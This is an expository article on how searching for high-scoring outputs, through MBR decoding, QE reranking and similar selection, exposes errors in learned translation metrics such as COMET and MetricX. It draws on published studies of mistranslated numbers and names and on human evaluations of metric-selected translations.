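# Finding outputs that fool learned text metrics through search and optimization

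## What learned metrics measure and why maximising them exposes their errors

An automatic evaluation metric is a program that scores text produced by another program, such as a translation, a summary or a reply in a dialogue. Human judgement is more reliable, but it is slow and expensive, so developers use metrics to compare systems and to decide whether a change has improved one. Most of the evidence about how metrics fail comes from machine translation, where they have long been used.

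The oldest metrics count the words or letters that a machine's text shares with a human-written one. Much evaluation now uses learned metrics, which are neural models that output a quality score for a generated text. Developers either train these models on human ratings or build them on a pretrained language model, a network that has already learned the patterns of a language from very large amounts of text. Learned metrics match human opinion closely enough that developers also use them to select training examples, pick the best of several outputs, and train systems to score higher.

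Learned metrics give high scores to some bad texts, and any method that raises the score tends to find them. Several research groups now deliberately search for the texts that a metric scores highest and then check whether they are any good. They have found examples ranging from slightly wrong translations to a German hotel review that one metric scores as an excellent translation of almost anything.

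### From a translation to a number

*Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the task with the Italian sentence "Non parliamo italiano" ("We don't speak Italian") and the machine translation "I don't speak Spanish!", which it scores at 25%. The translation is fluent and keeps the verb and the negation, but it gets the speaker and the language wrong. A good metric should give a similarly low score without human help.

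Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, write a metric as a function M(x, h, r), where x is the source text, h is the machine's output, and r is a reference, a correct human-written output to compare h with. Some metrics need all three inputs and some only two.

Lexical metrics need h and r, and they measure overlap. BLEU counts matching runs of words. If the reference is "We don't speak Italian" and punctuation is ignored, two of the four words in "I don't speak Spanish" match, one of its three two-word runs matches, and no longer run does. BLEU takes the geometric mean of these fractions for runs of one to four words, normally pooled over a whole test set, and lowers the result if the output is too short. A single zero makes the geometric mean zero, so people who score single sentences use a smoothed version. chrF compares runs of characters instead, which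 gives partial credit for the right word with a different ending. Neither handles paraphrase. "None of us speaks Italian" is a correct translation but shares only one word with the reference, while the wrong translation shares two. *BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) gives a similar case in which BLEU ranks "people like visiting places abroad" above "consumers prefer imported cars" when the reference is "people like foreign cars".

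BERTScore, their answer to this, also takes h and r but matches meanings instead of spellings. A pretrained model turns each token (a word or a piece of one) into an embedding, a list of numbers that depends on the token and on the sentence around it. The similarity of two tokens is the cosine of the angle between their embeddings. For each reference token the program finds the most similar token in the output, and the average of these best similarities is the recall:

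$$R = \frac{1}{|r|}\sum_{i}\max_{j}\ \mathbf{r}_i^{\top}\mathbf{h}_j$$

The same calculation from the output's side gives the precision P, which is usually combined with the recall R into a single score, F = 2PR/(P + R). "Spanish" and "Italian" occur in similar contexts, so their embeddings are probably close together, and naming the wrong language would lower the example's score less than it should.

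BARTScore is the logarithm of the probability that the language model BART assigns to one text given another, such as the output given the reference or the source. Scores are therefore negative, and closer to zero is better. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, call BARTScore a generation metric, as distinct from matching metrics such as BLEU and BERTScore and from regression metrics.

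A regression metric learns to predict the score a human rater would give. BLEURT takes the output and the reference, and COMET also takes the source. COMET is a pretrained multilingual model with an extra layer that turns its internal representation into a single score. It is fitted to past human ratings, and its scores are scaled to lie between 0 and 1 (Zouhar, Chen and colleagues, 2024, *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET*). Google's MetricX-25 uses the same approach with a larger base, the 12-billion-parameter language model Gemma 3. It takes the source, the reference and the translation as labelled blocks of text and returns an error score, so lower is better (Juraska, Domhan and colleagues, 2025, *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval*).

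Quality estimation (QE) metrics score a translation without a reference. CometKiwi, the QE counterpart of COMET, would receive only the Italian sentence and the English one. It can therefore score translations of sentences that no human has translated, so live systems can use it to choose among their own outputs. The last type is the language-model judge, a general-purpose model prompted to rate a translation. Some judges return only a number, while others list errors. *Hy-MT3* (2026), from Tencent's Hunyuan team, describes a judge called TransRubric that lists each error with its type and severity and then gives a score from 0 to 100.

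### The ratings behind the scores

Most public ratings of translations come from the yearly shared tasks of the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), in which research groups submit systems and people rate the results. Under direct assessment (DA), a rater, usually not an expert, scores each translation from 0 to 100. WMT has DA ratings from 2015 to 2023 in nearly 50 language pairs. Under Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a professional translator marks each error and its severity, and each minor error adds 1 point to the score and each major error 5. "I don't speak Spanish!" would get 10 points for two major errors, or 11 if the annotator also marked the exclamation mark as a minor error. Juraska and colleagues had MQM data for only seven language pairs, none of it older than 2020. In a newer scheme, error span annotation (ESA), experts mark the errors and then rate the translation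 on a slider from 0 ("broken") to 100 ("perfect").

Learned metrics are often trained on more than one type of human score. Juraska and colleagues first trained MetricX-25 on the plentiful DA scores, then on a mixture of MQM and DA scores, with a label in the input specifying which type of score to predict.

The ratings themselves are noisy. The Hunyuan team had ten professional annotators score the same 651 translations between Chinese and English on a 100-point scale. The standard deviation of the ten scores for each translation averaged 15.6 points. When their scores were used to pick the better of two translations, the average annotator agreed with a gold standard 54.7% of the time, even though experts had built that standard by revising the annotators' scores.

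Researchers compare metrics with human judgments at two levels, and a metric can look much better at the system level than at the segment level. At the system level, they average a metric's scores over a whole test set and check whether it ranks translation systems as people do. At the segment level, they check whether it identifies the better of two translations of the same sentence or paragraph. Zhang and colleagues reported a system-level correlation of 0.999 between BERTScore and human ratings of German-to-English systems from 2018, and even BLEU reached 0.971. For English to German, the version of MetricX-25 that uses references scored 86.6% on system-level agreement but 55.7% on segment-level agreement. Some segment pairs are tied, so random guessing would get fewer than half right, but the metric still got many pairs wrong.

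Averaging explains much of the gap. Suppose a metric's error on one translation has a standard deviation of 0.5 and errors on different sentences are independent. Over 1,000 sentences, the average error has a standard deviation of 0.5/√1000, or about 0.016. A metric can therefore rank systems very well while misjudging thousands of individual texts, and a search works on individual texts.

Newer metrics still agree imperfectly with human judgments. In the 2025 WMT evaluation, GPT-4.1, used as a judge, had the highest system-level agreement of any entrant (0.849), but its segment-level agreement was only 0.489, below plain chrF at 0.554. Judges did much better in 2026, when WMT measured segment-level agreement by a form of correlation. TransRubric reached 0.744, still short of a perfect 1, against 0.610 for the 2022 version of COMET and 0.601 for chrF.

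### Overrated outputs and blind spots

An overrated output is a text to which a metric gives a much higher score than careful human judges would. The gap must be large because careful judges differ among themselves, as the ten annotators did, so a difference of a few points is not evidence that an output is overrated. The German hotel review clearly fits this definition. Yan and colleagues scored it with BLEURT and got 0.83 against the reference "May the sunshine always be with you" and 0.90 against the single letter "a".

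A blind spot is a type of error that lowers a metric's score far too little, or not at all. Zouhar and colleagues found one when they tested COMET on text in the wrong language. A commercial system's English-to-Ukrainian translations averaged 0.832. When the researchers replaced them with the same system's Russian translations of the same sentences, the average fell only to 0.807. Fluent but unrelated Ukrainian sentences scored 0.472. A user who asked for Ukrainian and received Russian would therefore hardly see the failure in the score.

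Some overrated outputs share no obvious type of error but were written by the same model. Agrawal, Farinhas and colleagues (2024), in *Can Automatic Metrics Assess High-Quality Translations?*, found that GEMBA-MQM, a GPT-4-based judge, often reported no errors in GPT-4's own translations where human annotators had marked some.

### What a search consists of

Any search for outputs that a metric overrates, whatever its method, needs a source of candidates, a quantity to maximise, and a way to confirm without that metric that the output it finds is bad.

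The candidates may be a few dozen or a few hundred samples from an ordinary translation model. They may come from a generator trained with the metric as a reward, so that the pool itself shifts towards outputs that score well. Or an algorithm may build a string token by token, or edit an existing translation a little at a time. The source of the candidates largely determines how strange the results can be. Samples from a good translation model are mostly decent translations, while a token-by-token search can reach strings that no human or machine translator would produce.

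The search often maximises the metric's score for a single output. Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding maximises a candidate's average score when each of the other candidates in turn serves as the reference. A search for one text that fools the metric on any input maximises that text's average score over many inputs. A search can also maximise the disagreement between a metric and a judge, which targets errors directly instead of relying on high scores to reveal them.

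A search picks the output that the metric scores highest, so evidence that this output is bad has to come from outside the metric. Pombal and colleagues write the ordinary score as M(x, h(x), r), where the output h(x) was produced without the metric. After a search, the output also depends on the metric, and the score becomes M(x, h(x; M), r). They call the resulting distortion metric interference. It occurs even in routine evaluations. Some entrants to WMT tune their translation systems on automatic metrics. When Lavie and colleagues left out the systems that might have done so, the system-level agreement of the 2022 version of COMET with human ratings rose from 0.709 to 0.770. The figure for chrF, which hardly anyone now tunes on, changed by 0.003.

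Human raters are the best independent check on a metric, but also the most expensive. Other metrics are easier to use, but many were trained on the same WMT ratings and build on similar pretrained models, so they can share the error that the search has exploited. Some errors are obvious without an expert, such as a hotel review offered as a translation of "a".

### The best of a hundred

An illustrative calculation, with made-up numbers, shows why taking the maximum favours errors. Let the score of a candidate be its true quality plus the metric's error:

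$$S = Q + E$$

Suppose a metric's score S is the sum of a text's true quality Q and the metric's error E, which are independent and normally distributed around zero with standard deviations σ_Q and σ_E = 0.5. The standard deviation of S is then √(σ_Q² + σ_E²). If we draw 100 candidates and keep the one with the highest S, its expected score is about 2.508 times that standard deviation. On average, error accounts for a fraction σ_E²/(σ_Q² + σ_E²) of the winner's score.

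Suppose the same metric, with the same errors, scores two pools of candidates. Quality has a spread of 1 in the varied pool and 0.3 in the pool of similar candidates.

| | Quality spread 1 | Quality spread 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of the scores | 1.12 | 0.58 |
| Winner's score above the average | 2.80 | 1.46 |
| Part due to metric error | 0.56 (20%) | 1.08 (74%) |
| Part due to real quality | 2.24 | 0.39 |
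| Correlation of score with quality | 0.89 | 0.51 |

In the varied pool, the winner is nearly as good as its score suggests. In the uniform pool, about three quarters of the winner's apparent advantage is error, because selection rewards error more when the candidates are closer in quality. The correlation in the last row drops from 0.89 to 0.51 although the metric has not changed, so a correlation measured on a mix of good and bad translations is a poor guide to how the metric will perform on twenty good ones.

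Learned metrics correlate less with human scores when they compare good translations of the same source text. Agrawal and colleagues measured the rank correlation between metric scores and human MQM scores for English-to-German translations from 2023. COMET's correlation was 0.58 across all translations, 0.46 within sets of translations of the same source, and 0.20 within those sets when no translation had major errors. MetricX-23's correlation fell from 0.68 to 0.45 to 0.30 across the same groupings. GEMBA-MQM had the highest correlation in the last grouping, but it was only 0.37. Part of the last drop comes from ties, since many good translations have the same MQM score and therefore no correct order. But a strong modern system that picks its output by metric score has to choose among good translations of one source.

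The calculation is too optimistic in giving E the same spread for every text. Under that assumption, a longer search always helps a little. With 1,000 candidates rather than 100, the winner from the uniform pool would have an expected true quality of 0.50 above the average instead of 0.39. Its score would also contain more error, but it would not be a bad text. Yet searches do turn up terrible texts, because the assumption fails for texts unlike any in the metric's training data. Suppose a pool contains one such text with a true quality of −4, and the metric overrates it by 7. Its score of 3 beats the 2.80 expected of the best ordinary candidate in the varied pool. If the spread were really 0.5, an error of 7 would be fourteen standard deviations, which practically never happens. But training does not constrain the error on a kind of text that no human ever rated.

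Empty strings are a simple example of outputs that learned metrics misjudge. COMET learned from ratings of real machine translations, which are rarely empty. When Zouhar and colleagues scored a file of blank lines as a German-to-English translation, CometKiwi gave the blanks an average of 0.537, against 0.794 for a real system. The blank scored higher than the real translation for 8 of 550 sentences. Its score also varied with the source sentence, although an empty translation is equally bad for every source.

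Standard tests of metrics include little very poor or malformed output. *MSLC25* (Knowles, Larkin and Lo, 2025) provides a test set of low-quality output, empty strings and text in wrong or mixed languages because the usual WMT submissions span a narrower range of quality. WMT's own 2025 data did include some such failures, such as Serbian written in the Latin alphabet when the task called for Cyrillic, and metrics missed many of them. Lavie and colleagues measured how well each rater identified translations that a first human annotator had scored below 10 out of 100, using F1, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms. A second human annotator reached 86%, the best automatic rater, a GPT model, reached 74%, and the 2022 version of COMET reached 42%.

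## Choosing the top-scoring output from a pool of samples

The simplest way to search for overrated outputs is to have an unmodified translation model produce many translations of one sentence, score them with a metric, and keep the one with the highest score. Developers introduced this procedure to get better translations, and some still use it. Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) warned in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* that their metric-based ranking might favour entrants who did. The procedure also works as a test of the metric. In *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Amrhein and Sennrich (2022) found wrong years and misspelt names in several of the translations chosen with COMET, although most of the other candidates had those details right.

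### Averaging over samples

A neural translation model assigns a probability to every possible translation of a sentence, and the traditional goal is to output the most probable one. No program can check every possible string, so most systems use beam search, which builds a translation token by token without using a metric, keeping only the few most probable beginnings at each step.

Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding looks for the translation with the best expected score. Suppose we knew the probability P(y | x) that a human translator would turn the source x into the translation y. If u(h, y) is the score a metric gives to the candidate h with y as the reference, the best candidate is

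$$h^{*} = \arg\max_{h}\ \sum_{y} P(y \mid x)\, u(h, y)$$

The metric used as u is the utility metric. An older formulation replaces the score with a loss and minimises its expected value, the risk, which explains the name.

Nobody can compute this formula, so MBR decoding replaces most of it. The probabilities of human translations are unknown, and the translation model's own probabilities take their place, as *Model-Based Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding for Text Generation* (2023) explains. An average over random samples from the model replaces the sum over all possible translations. The program also picks its winner from a finite pool, and usually the same samples serve both as candidates and as pseudo-references, the stand-ins for human references. With a pool C of N samples, the rule becomes

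$$h^{*} = \arg\max_{h \in C}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{h' \in C} u(x, h, h')$$

The source x appears in u because COMET reads it as well.

To translate one sentence, the program first draws its samples, say 100. In ancestral sampling, it draws each token at random according to the model's probabilities, given the source and the tokens so far, until it draws the end-of-sentence marker. It then scores each sample against each of the other 99 as if they were human references, averages each sample's scores, and outputs the sample with the highest average. Probable translations often come up more than once, and *High Quality Rather than High Model Probability* (2021) keeps the duplicates so that more probable translations have more weight in the average.

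Averaging favours translations that resemble many of the other samples. A model that gets a year wrong in one sample will often get it right in most of the rest, and those should lower the wrong sample's score, provided the utility metric is sensitive to the difference. In an invented example, samples A and B have the correct year, 1970, and C has 1980. C's wording is slightly closer to A's and to B's than theirs is to each other, so a metric that ignores the year would give C the highest average score.

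| Utility metric | A with B | A with C | B with C | Average for A | Average for B | Average for C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores numbers | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.82 | **0.85** | C |
| Counts overlapping characters | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.60 | **0.69** | 0.65 | 0.64 | A |

Two of the three samples have the right year, but the first metric scores only the wording, and the sample with the wrong year gets the highest score.

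A small deduction for conflicting years would have prevented this. Suppose the first metric subtracted d whenever two samples had different years. C's year differs from both of the others, so its average falls by d. A's year differs from only one, so its average falls by d/2. C led A by 0.02, so A wins if d exceeds 0.04.

Correct candidates therefore also lose points when their pseudo-references contain mistakes. Suppose the metric deducts d when a candidate and a pseudo-reference give different years, and a share p of a large pool has the same wrong year. A candidate with that wrong year loses (1 − p)d on average and a correct one loses pd, so the net penalty for the error is (1 − 2p)d. If 30% of the samples have the wrong year, the net penalty is only 40% of d.

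### Scoring against the source, and what each method costs

*Quality-Aware Decoding for Neural Machine Translation* (2022) compares MBR decoding with QE reranking, which draws the same kind of pool but scores each candidate once, against the source alone. Reranking uses no pseudo-references, so faulty ones can't dilute the penalty for an error. But it also can't use a correct majority of samples to reject a mistake, so it depends on the metric to detect when a candidate disagrees with the source.

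For 100 samples, QE reranking needs 100 metric scores and MBR decoding needs 100 × 99 = 9,900. The number of scores grows linearly with the number of samples for QE reranking and quadratically for MBR decoding. *Efficient Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding using Low-Rank Matrix Completion Algorithms* (2024) points out that MBR's pairwise scoring takes negligible computation with BLEU or chrF but not with a neural metric, which may have to run a large network for every pair.

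COMET's large pretrained model processes the source and each translation separately, and only a small final layer combines the results into a score. Amrhein and Sennrich therefore ran the large model once for the source and once for each sample, then scored all the pairs in parallel from the stored results. This does not work for MetricX-25, which reads the source, reference and translation together.

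Other ways to reduce computation slightly change the search. *Linear-time Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding with Reference Aggregation* (2024) merges the representations of all the pseudo-references into one and scores each candidate against it, so computation grows linearly with the size of the pool. COMET loses some accuracy, but less than it would with fewer pseudo-references. *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag, 2024) first filtered 128 samples with a QE metric, in some versions down to 32, then used MBR decoding to choose among those left. If the 32 remaining samples also serve as the pseudo-references, this takes 128 QE scores and 992 pair scores, compared with 16,256 pair scores for the full pool.

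MBR decoding has an advantage for testing metrics that partly makes up for the computation it requires. Part of a metric's error depends on the particular pair of texts, and part belongs to the candidate whatever the reference. Averaging over 99 pseudo-references shrinks the first part, as averaging over a test set shrinks errors on single sentences, but the second part doesn't change. When a bad translation wins, an accidental match with one reference is therefore unlikely to be the cause, and a consistent weakness of the metric is more likely.

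*Overfitting Mitigation via Singular Value Decomposition in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (2026) finds that a larger pool of pseudo-references generally improves the translations but also gives the decoder more chances to exploit quirks of the utility metric. It reports the same overfitting across several variants of MBR decoding and in summarization.

### What COMET picked from a hundred translations

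Amrhein and Sennrich trained a standard Transformer translation model on about 5.6 million sentence pairs for each direction between German and English. They then drew 100 ancestral samples for each sentence in the WMT 2021 news test set, which has 1,000 German sentences and 1,002 English ones. The set was suitable because each sentence has at least two human translations and neither of their COMET models had been trained on it.

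They ran MBR decoding on these samples with four utility metrics. Two were lexical metrics, BLEU and chrF++ (a version of chrF that also counts words). The other two were COMET models, one from 2020 trained to predict DA scores and one from 2021 trained to predict MQM scores. Random samples contain more mistakes than beam search outputs, so the pool included errors that were rare in COMET's training data.

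They first read and compared the outputs picked with chrF++ and with COMET. One German sentence reports that a musician named Green left his band in 1970. The chrF++ choice kept the year, but the COMET choice was "Three years after the creation, Green left the band in 1980." In a headline quoting Algeria's President Tebboune, the COMET choice misspelled his name as "Tebboene".

To see whether such cases were common, they used a script to compare the digits in each output with those in the source. They also used a language-analysis program to find the names of people in the output and in a human reference, and compared the two lists. The scores below are F1 percentages.

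| Output | Numbers, German to English | Numbers, English to German | Names, German to English | Names, English to German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second human translation | 94.8 | 95.7 | 73.7 | 77.7 |
| Beam search | 95.9 | 95.7 | 71.6 | 70.0 |
| MBR with chrF++ | 91.2 | 93.4 | 67.6 | 62.4 |
| MBR with BLEU | 93.9 | 91.4 | 65.1 | 62.5 |
| MBR with COMET (DA) | 90.3 | 89.1 | 65.3 | 54.2 |
| MBR with COMET (MQM) | 82.4 | 77.1 | 58.2 | 53.3 |

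Even the human translations score well below 100, because the script counts some correct translations as errors, such as "15:00" for "3 pm".

Beam search did best among the automatic methods in every column. That gap alone proves little about COMET, since MBR decoding with chrF++ also fell behind beam search, and part of the loss comes from the poorer quality of random samples. Comparing the utility metrics with each other isolates the metric's effect, because they all chose from the same pool. On numbers, both COMET models did worse than both lexical metrics in both directions. Results on names were less consistent. From English into German, the DA model scored about eight points below BLEU and chrF++, but from German into English it was level with BLEU.

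Amrhein and Sennrich then checked by hand every number that the script had marked as wrong in the MBR outputs. False alarms made up about 3% of all numbers with every utility metric. But genuine errors made up 4.4% of numbers with BLEU, 4.6% with chrF++, 7.2% with the DA version of COMET and 16.6% with the MQM version.

Some of that 16.6% comes from the way MBR decoding uses the metric. COMET learned to compare a translation with a human reference, but in MBR decoding it compared samples with other samples, known as pseudo-references. When Amrhein and Sennrich instead picked the sample closest to the two human translations, the MQM model's F1 score for numbers rose by about nine points in each direction, while the DA model's hardly changed. From German into English, the MQM model scored 91.4, and both models were now about level with BLEU. From English into German, the MQM model scored 86.0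 and the DA model 88.8, still below BLEU (92.1) and chrF++ (93.6). The pseudo-references therefore explain a large part of the MQM model's much higher error rate but little of the DA model's weakness with numbers.

### Changing one detail at a time

The outputs in a pool differ in many ways at once, so a wrong number in the top-scoring output could be a side effect of something else. Amrhein and Sennrich therefore measured how much a single error affects the score. They used the human translation as the candidate and the 100 samples for each sentence as fixed pseudo-references, then made one change to the candidate and recorded how far its average score fell. They tested only the DA version of COMET, which its developers recommended at the time.

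They changed a number by adding, deleting or substituting one digit, or by replacing the whole number. They made the same changes to a name, with letters instead of digits, and to a random noun for comparison.

On average, changing a number lowered the score by 0.037, changing a name by 0.068 and changing a noun by 0.232, about six times the drop for a number. The smallest drop, 0.011, came from substituting one digit in a German translation. Some of the difference may arise because a sentence with one wrong digit remains fluent, whereas a noun with one wrong letter is usually a misspelling. But the gap persisted when whole words were replaced. From German into English, a different number lowered the score by 0.064, a different name by 0.122 and a different noun by 0.320.

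The scores of this COMET model do not lie between 0 and 1, so these penalties are easier to judge against other changes in score. Replacing the translation with an unrelated sentence lowered the score by 1.28 for German to English and 1.56 for English to German. Replacing one human translation with the other, which should make little difference, raised or lowered a sentence's score by 0.111 on average, three times the typical penalty for a wrong number. In a pool where candidates also differ in wording, slightly better phrasing is enough to rank a translation with the wrong year above one with the right year.

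BLEU behaved differently, with average losses on its 0 to 100 scale of 1.69 for numbers, 1.70 for names and 1.05 for nouns. chrF++ fell most for names (2.31), and slightly less for numbers (1.32) than for nouns (1.41). The losses for nouns are low partly because there is no match to lose when none of the samples contains the noun that the human translator chose.

Pseudo-references could still be the cause, because a wrong number in the candidate stands out less when some of the 100 samples also contain wrong numbers, as the three-sample example suggests. Amrhein and Sennrich repeated the analysis with the two human translations in place of the samples and the beam search output as the candidate. The penalties grew to 0.068 for numbers, 0.123 for names and 0.360 for nouns. COMET was nearly twice as sensitive to numbers and names when it had good references. But the penalty for a damaged noun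 was still about five times that for a damaged number and three times that for a damaged name, so poor pseudo-references are not the whole cause.

This result is compatible with the WMT 2021 metrics task, in which COMET usually scored a correct translation above one with swapped numbers. A penalty of 0.037 is enough to distinguish two otherwise identical sentences, but a real pool seldom contains such a pair. Amrhein and Sennrich also retrained COMET on artificial examples of these errors, which reduced the weakness but did not eliminate it.

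### Numbers and names in later metrics

The 2022 search covered one family of metrics and one pair of languages. Its translation models were also modest, and a stronger model would put fewer wrong numbers into the pool. Kovacs and colleagues, for example, sampled from Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro with epsilon sampling, which never draws tokens whose probability falls below a small threshold. Such a pool contains fewer errors that could go unpenalized by a metric.

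Number errors persist, though. Tang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Numerical Translation with Large Language Models*, tested open models on ten types of numbers from Chinese and English business texts. Most of the models struggled, and even Llama 3.1 8B, a small but then recent model, got up to 20% of cases wrong when the number had a large unit such as "million" or "billion". Chinese groups large numbers by ten thousand instead of by thousand, so a translator has to convert them.

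Later metrics have improved more on names than on numbers. *Challenging the State-of-the-art Machine Translation Metrics from a Linguistic Perspective*, a 2023 evaluation on about 21,000 test items, still lists names and measurement units among the hardest phenomena from English into German, the direction in which the outputs picked with COMET had the most wrong names. In *Evaluating Multilingual Sentence Embeddings for Translation Error Detection*, Kalogeros, Ntalakas and colleagues (2026) tested the 2022 version of CometKiwi on Greek translations of English sentences. Two translation experts put one error into each correct translation, and the researchers counted how often CometKiwi scored the correct version higher.

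| Type of error | Examples | Correct version scored higher | Average difference in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different name | 150 | 98.7% | 0.113 |
| Different number | 150 | 89.3% | 0.015 |
| Different date or time | 75 | 72.0% | 0.003 |

A wrong year belongs in the last row, where random guessing would give 50%. For anyone who reranks with this metric, the differences in score matter as much as the percentages. Two samples from a translation model rarely differ in the date alone, and almost any difference in wording could outweigh a score difference of 0.003. General-purpose sentence-embedding models, which had no training on translation ratings, did better on these errors. All five that Kalogeros and colleagues tried reached at least 96.7% on numbers and 93.3% on dates and times by comparing the embeddings of the English and Greek sentences. CometKiwi's result on names is reassuring,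 but the experts replaced whole names, which is easier to detect than a slip such as "Tebboene".

A SemEval-2025 competition on translating names combined COMET with a separate measure of how many names each system got right. *HausaNLP at SemEval-2025 Task 2* (2025) reports that the team's three approaches had similar COMET scores, but the ones that used Gemini translated names better. With COMET alone, the team would have had little reason to choose one over another.

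Kim, Park and Kim (2026), in *REBEAL*, tested larger metrics with wrong names in the reference, as can happen in MBR decoding when a pseudo-reference is faulty. They held the translation fixed, had GPT-5.5 replace names in a human-edited reference, and compared the scores before and after. If the score does not fall, the metric has missed the mismatch. Among the references with the fewest names to replace, the score rose for 38% of segments with xCOMET-XXL, a large successor to COMET, and for 30% with MetricX-24-XXL. Across all references, it rose for 27% and 23% of segments, respectively, and fell on average for both metrics. These results are weaker than their conclusion that no metric detects a swapped name.

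Even these rates may be too high. The same replacements raised chrF by 43 points on average, more than changing a name in the reference could add by itself, since the translation stayed the same. The rewritten references probably also differed from the originals in other ways that brought them closer to the translations, which would have raised the learned metrics' scores too.

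## Whether people and other metrics agree with the chosen outputs

A translation with a wrong year can still be the best in its pool if the rest of it is better, so checking numbers and names cannot show whether selecting by a metric improves translations overall. Showing this requires human ratings of whole translations and a baseline produced without a metric. The usual baseline is greedy decoding, in which the model produces a single output by taking the most probable token at each step.

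### Seventeen metrics and six language pairs

Kovacs and colleagues drew their 128 samples from Gemini 1.0 Pro for every segment (a sentence or short paragraph) in 14 language pairs. They selected outputs by MBR decoding with 12 reference-based metrics and by reranking with five QE metrics. They then scored each set of selected outputs with every metric, including the one that selected it. Some of the average scores are below. Lower is better for MetricX, and higher is better for the rest.

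| Output selected with | MetricX | XCOMET-XXL | CometKiwi23-XXL | COMET-22 | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No metric (greedy decoding) | 1.58 | 82.3 | 76.8 | 85.2 | 57.2 |
| MetricX | **0.66** | 85.5 | 79.0 | 84.9 | 50.3 |
| MetricX-QE | 0.90 | 84.4 | 78.3 | 84.4 | 49.3 |
| XCOMET-XXL | 1.25 | **89.9** | 80.8 | 85.0 | 50.4 |
| CometKiwi23-XXL | 1.43 | 86.6 | **85.5** | 85.2 | 51.7 |
| COMET-22 | 1.40 | 84.7 | 79.3 | **87.4** | 55.3 |

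Outputs selected with a given metric scored best on that metric. This is guaranteed for QE metrics, since reranking keeps the highest-scoring sample, but not for the others, because MBR decoding compared samples with each other and the final scores used human references. In the first three columns, every selection also scored better than greedy decoding, whichever metric was used to select. A developer who selected with MetricX and checked with XCOMET-XXL would have reported a clear improvement. COMET-22 is an exception among the learned metrics, since only the outputs selected with COMET-22 scored above greedy decoding on it in this table. chrF scores fell in every row.

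Raters judged 400 segments in each of six language pairs: English into German, Hausa, Swahili, Hindi and Malayalam, and Chinese into English. They marked errors under MQM, and one rater scored all the translations of each segment so that a strict rater could not put one method at a disadvantage.

Selecting translations with a single metric did not generally beat greedy decoding. In four cases it was significantly worse: MetricX from Chinese into English, MetricX-QE into Malayalam, AfriCOMET-QE (a version of COMET for African languages) into Swahili, and IndicCOMET (a version for Indian languages) into Malayalam. Other learned metrics, including MetricX and XCOMET-XXL, rated those translations significantly better than the greedy ones. Selecting with a group of metrics did beat greedy decoding.

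The four significant losses are stronger evidence than the general absence of a gain, because a study with 400 segments, one rater for each translation and noisy ratings could have missed a small improvement. It did not miss an improvement as large as the one in the automatic scores, where MetricX's error score fell by more than half.

The types of error also changed. For the Chinese user reviews in the test set, the average error points per segment were as follows, where "other" covers style, terminology and local conventions such as date formats.

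| Output selected with | Fluency | Accuracy | Other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No metric (greedy decoding) | 0.51 | 1.23 | 0.54 | 2.28 |
| MetricX | 0.22 | 2.36 | 0.35 | 2.93 |
| MetricX-QE | 0.18 | 2.20 | 0.33 | 2.71 |
| XCOMET-XXL | 0.23 | 2.24 | 0.36 | 2.83 |
| CometKiwi23-XXL | 0.31 | 1.92 | 0.38 | 2.62 |
| COMET-22 | 0.32 | 1.75 | 0.38 | 2.45 |

Selecting with any of the five metrics gave more fluent English that was less faithful to the Chinese, and in each case the lost accuracy outweighed the gain in fluency. Most other results were less clear-cut. In English-to-German news, selection with MetricX made both fluency and accuracy worse (the total error score rose from 1.95 to 3.47), while in English-to-German user reviews it cut accuracy errors from 2.32 to 0.89 and the total fell slightly. But accuracy fell in most of the language pairs.

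### The seller who had nothing in stock

One segment shows how a fluent mistranslation wins. A customer has phoned to ask whether an order has shipped, and the next Chinese sentence means, word for word, "Seller says not yet, can ship in the afternoon." The greedy translation was correct but clumsy, and the rater deducted one point for fluency.

MBR decoding with MetricX and with XCOMET-XXL picked the same sample, in which the sellers "don't have it in stock yet" but can ship it that afternoon. It reads more naturally than the greedy version but makes little sense, and the rater deducted 10 points for accuracy and one for fluency. The Chinese source has only "not yet", and the missing verb is in the previous sentence. The translation model probably did not see that sentence, since Kovacs and colleagues translated one segment at a time. The model had to guess the verb, and several samples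 got it wrong.

MetricX gave the mistranslation an error score of 0.259, against 0.659 for the greedy version. It gave almost the same score, 0.264, to another sample, in which the goods were "not ready yet", although the rater deducted 10 points from the mistranslation for accuracy errors and nothing from this sample. XCOMET-XXL was even less help, because it scored every translation that Kovacs and colleagues list for this segment between 0.997 and 1.000. But CometKiwi23-XXL, COMET-22 and MetricX-QE all rated the mistranslation worse than the greedy version.

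The example also shows how noisy human ratings are. The rater deducted five accuracy points from another candidate, which said "it is not yet ready", although nearly the same words had lost no points elsewhere.

### Why earlier raters liked metric-selected translations

Earlier human evaluations had found the opposite. Kovacs and colleagues cite three, including the 2022 study *High Quality Rather than High Model Probability*, in which raters preferred outputs chosen with a single metric to greedy ones. Markus Freitag worked on all three and on the 2024 study, so a disagreement between research groups about how to rate translations is unlikely to explain the reversal.

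Their explanation is that translation models have improved. Older models wrote awkward sentences, and choosing samples with a metric that favours fluency could remove much of the awkwardness, which outweighed the occasional mistranslation. Gemini's greedy output was already fluent, so there was little awkwardness to remove, and the mistranslations remained. In the earlier work, raters scored professional human references above the machine output, but in 2024 they scored greedy decoding above the references in all six pairs.

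The made-up pools in the first section lead to the same expectation, since selecting among candidates of similar quality gained little over the average sample. Greedy decoding usually produces better output than a typical sample because it avoids the unlucky draws of random sampling, so selection has to make up that difference before it improves on greedy decoding.

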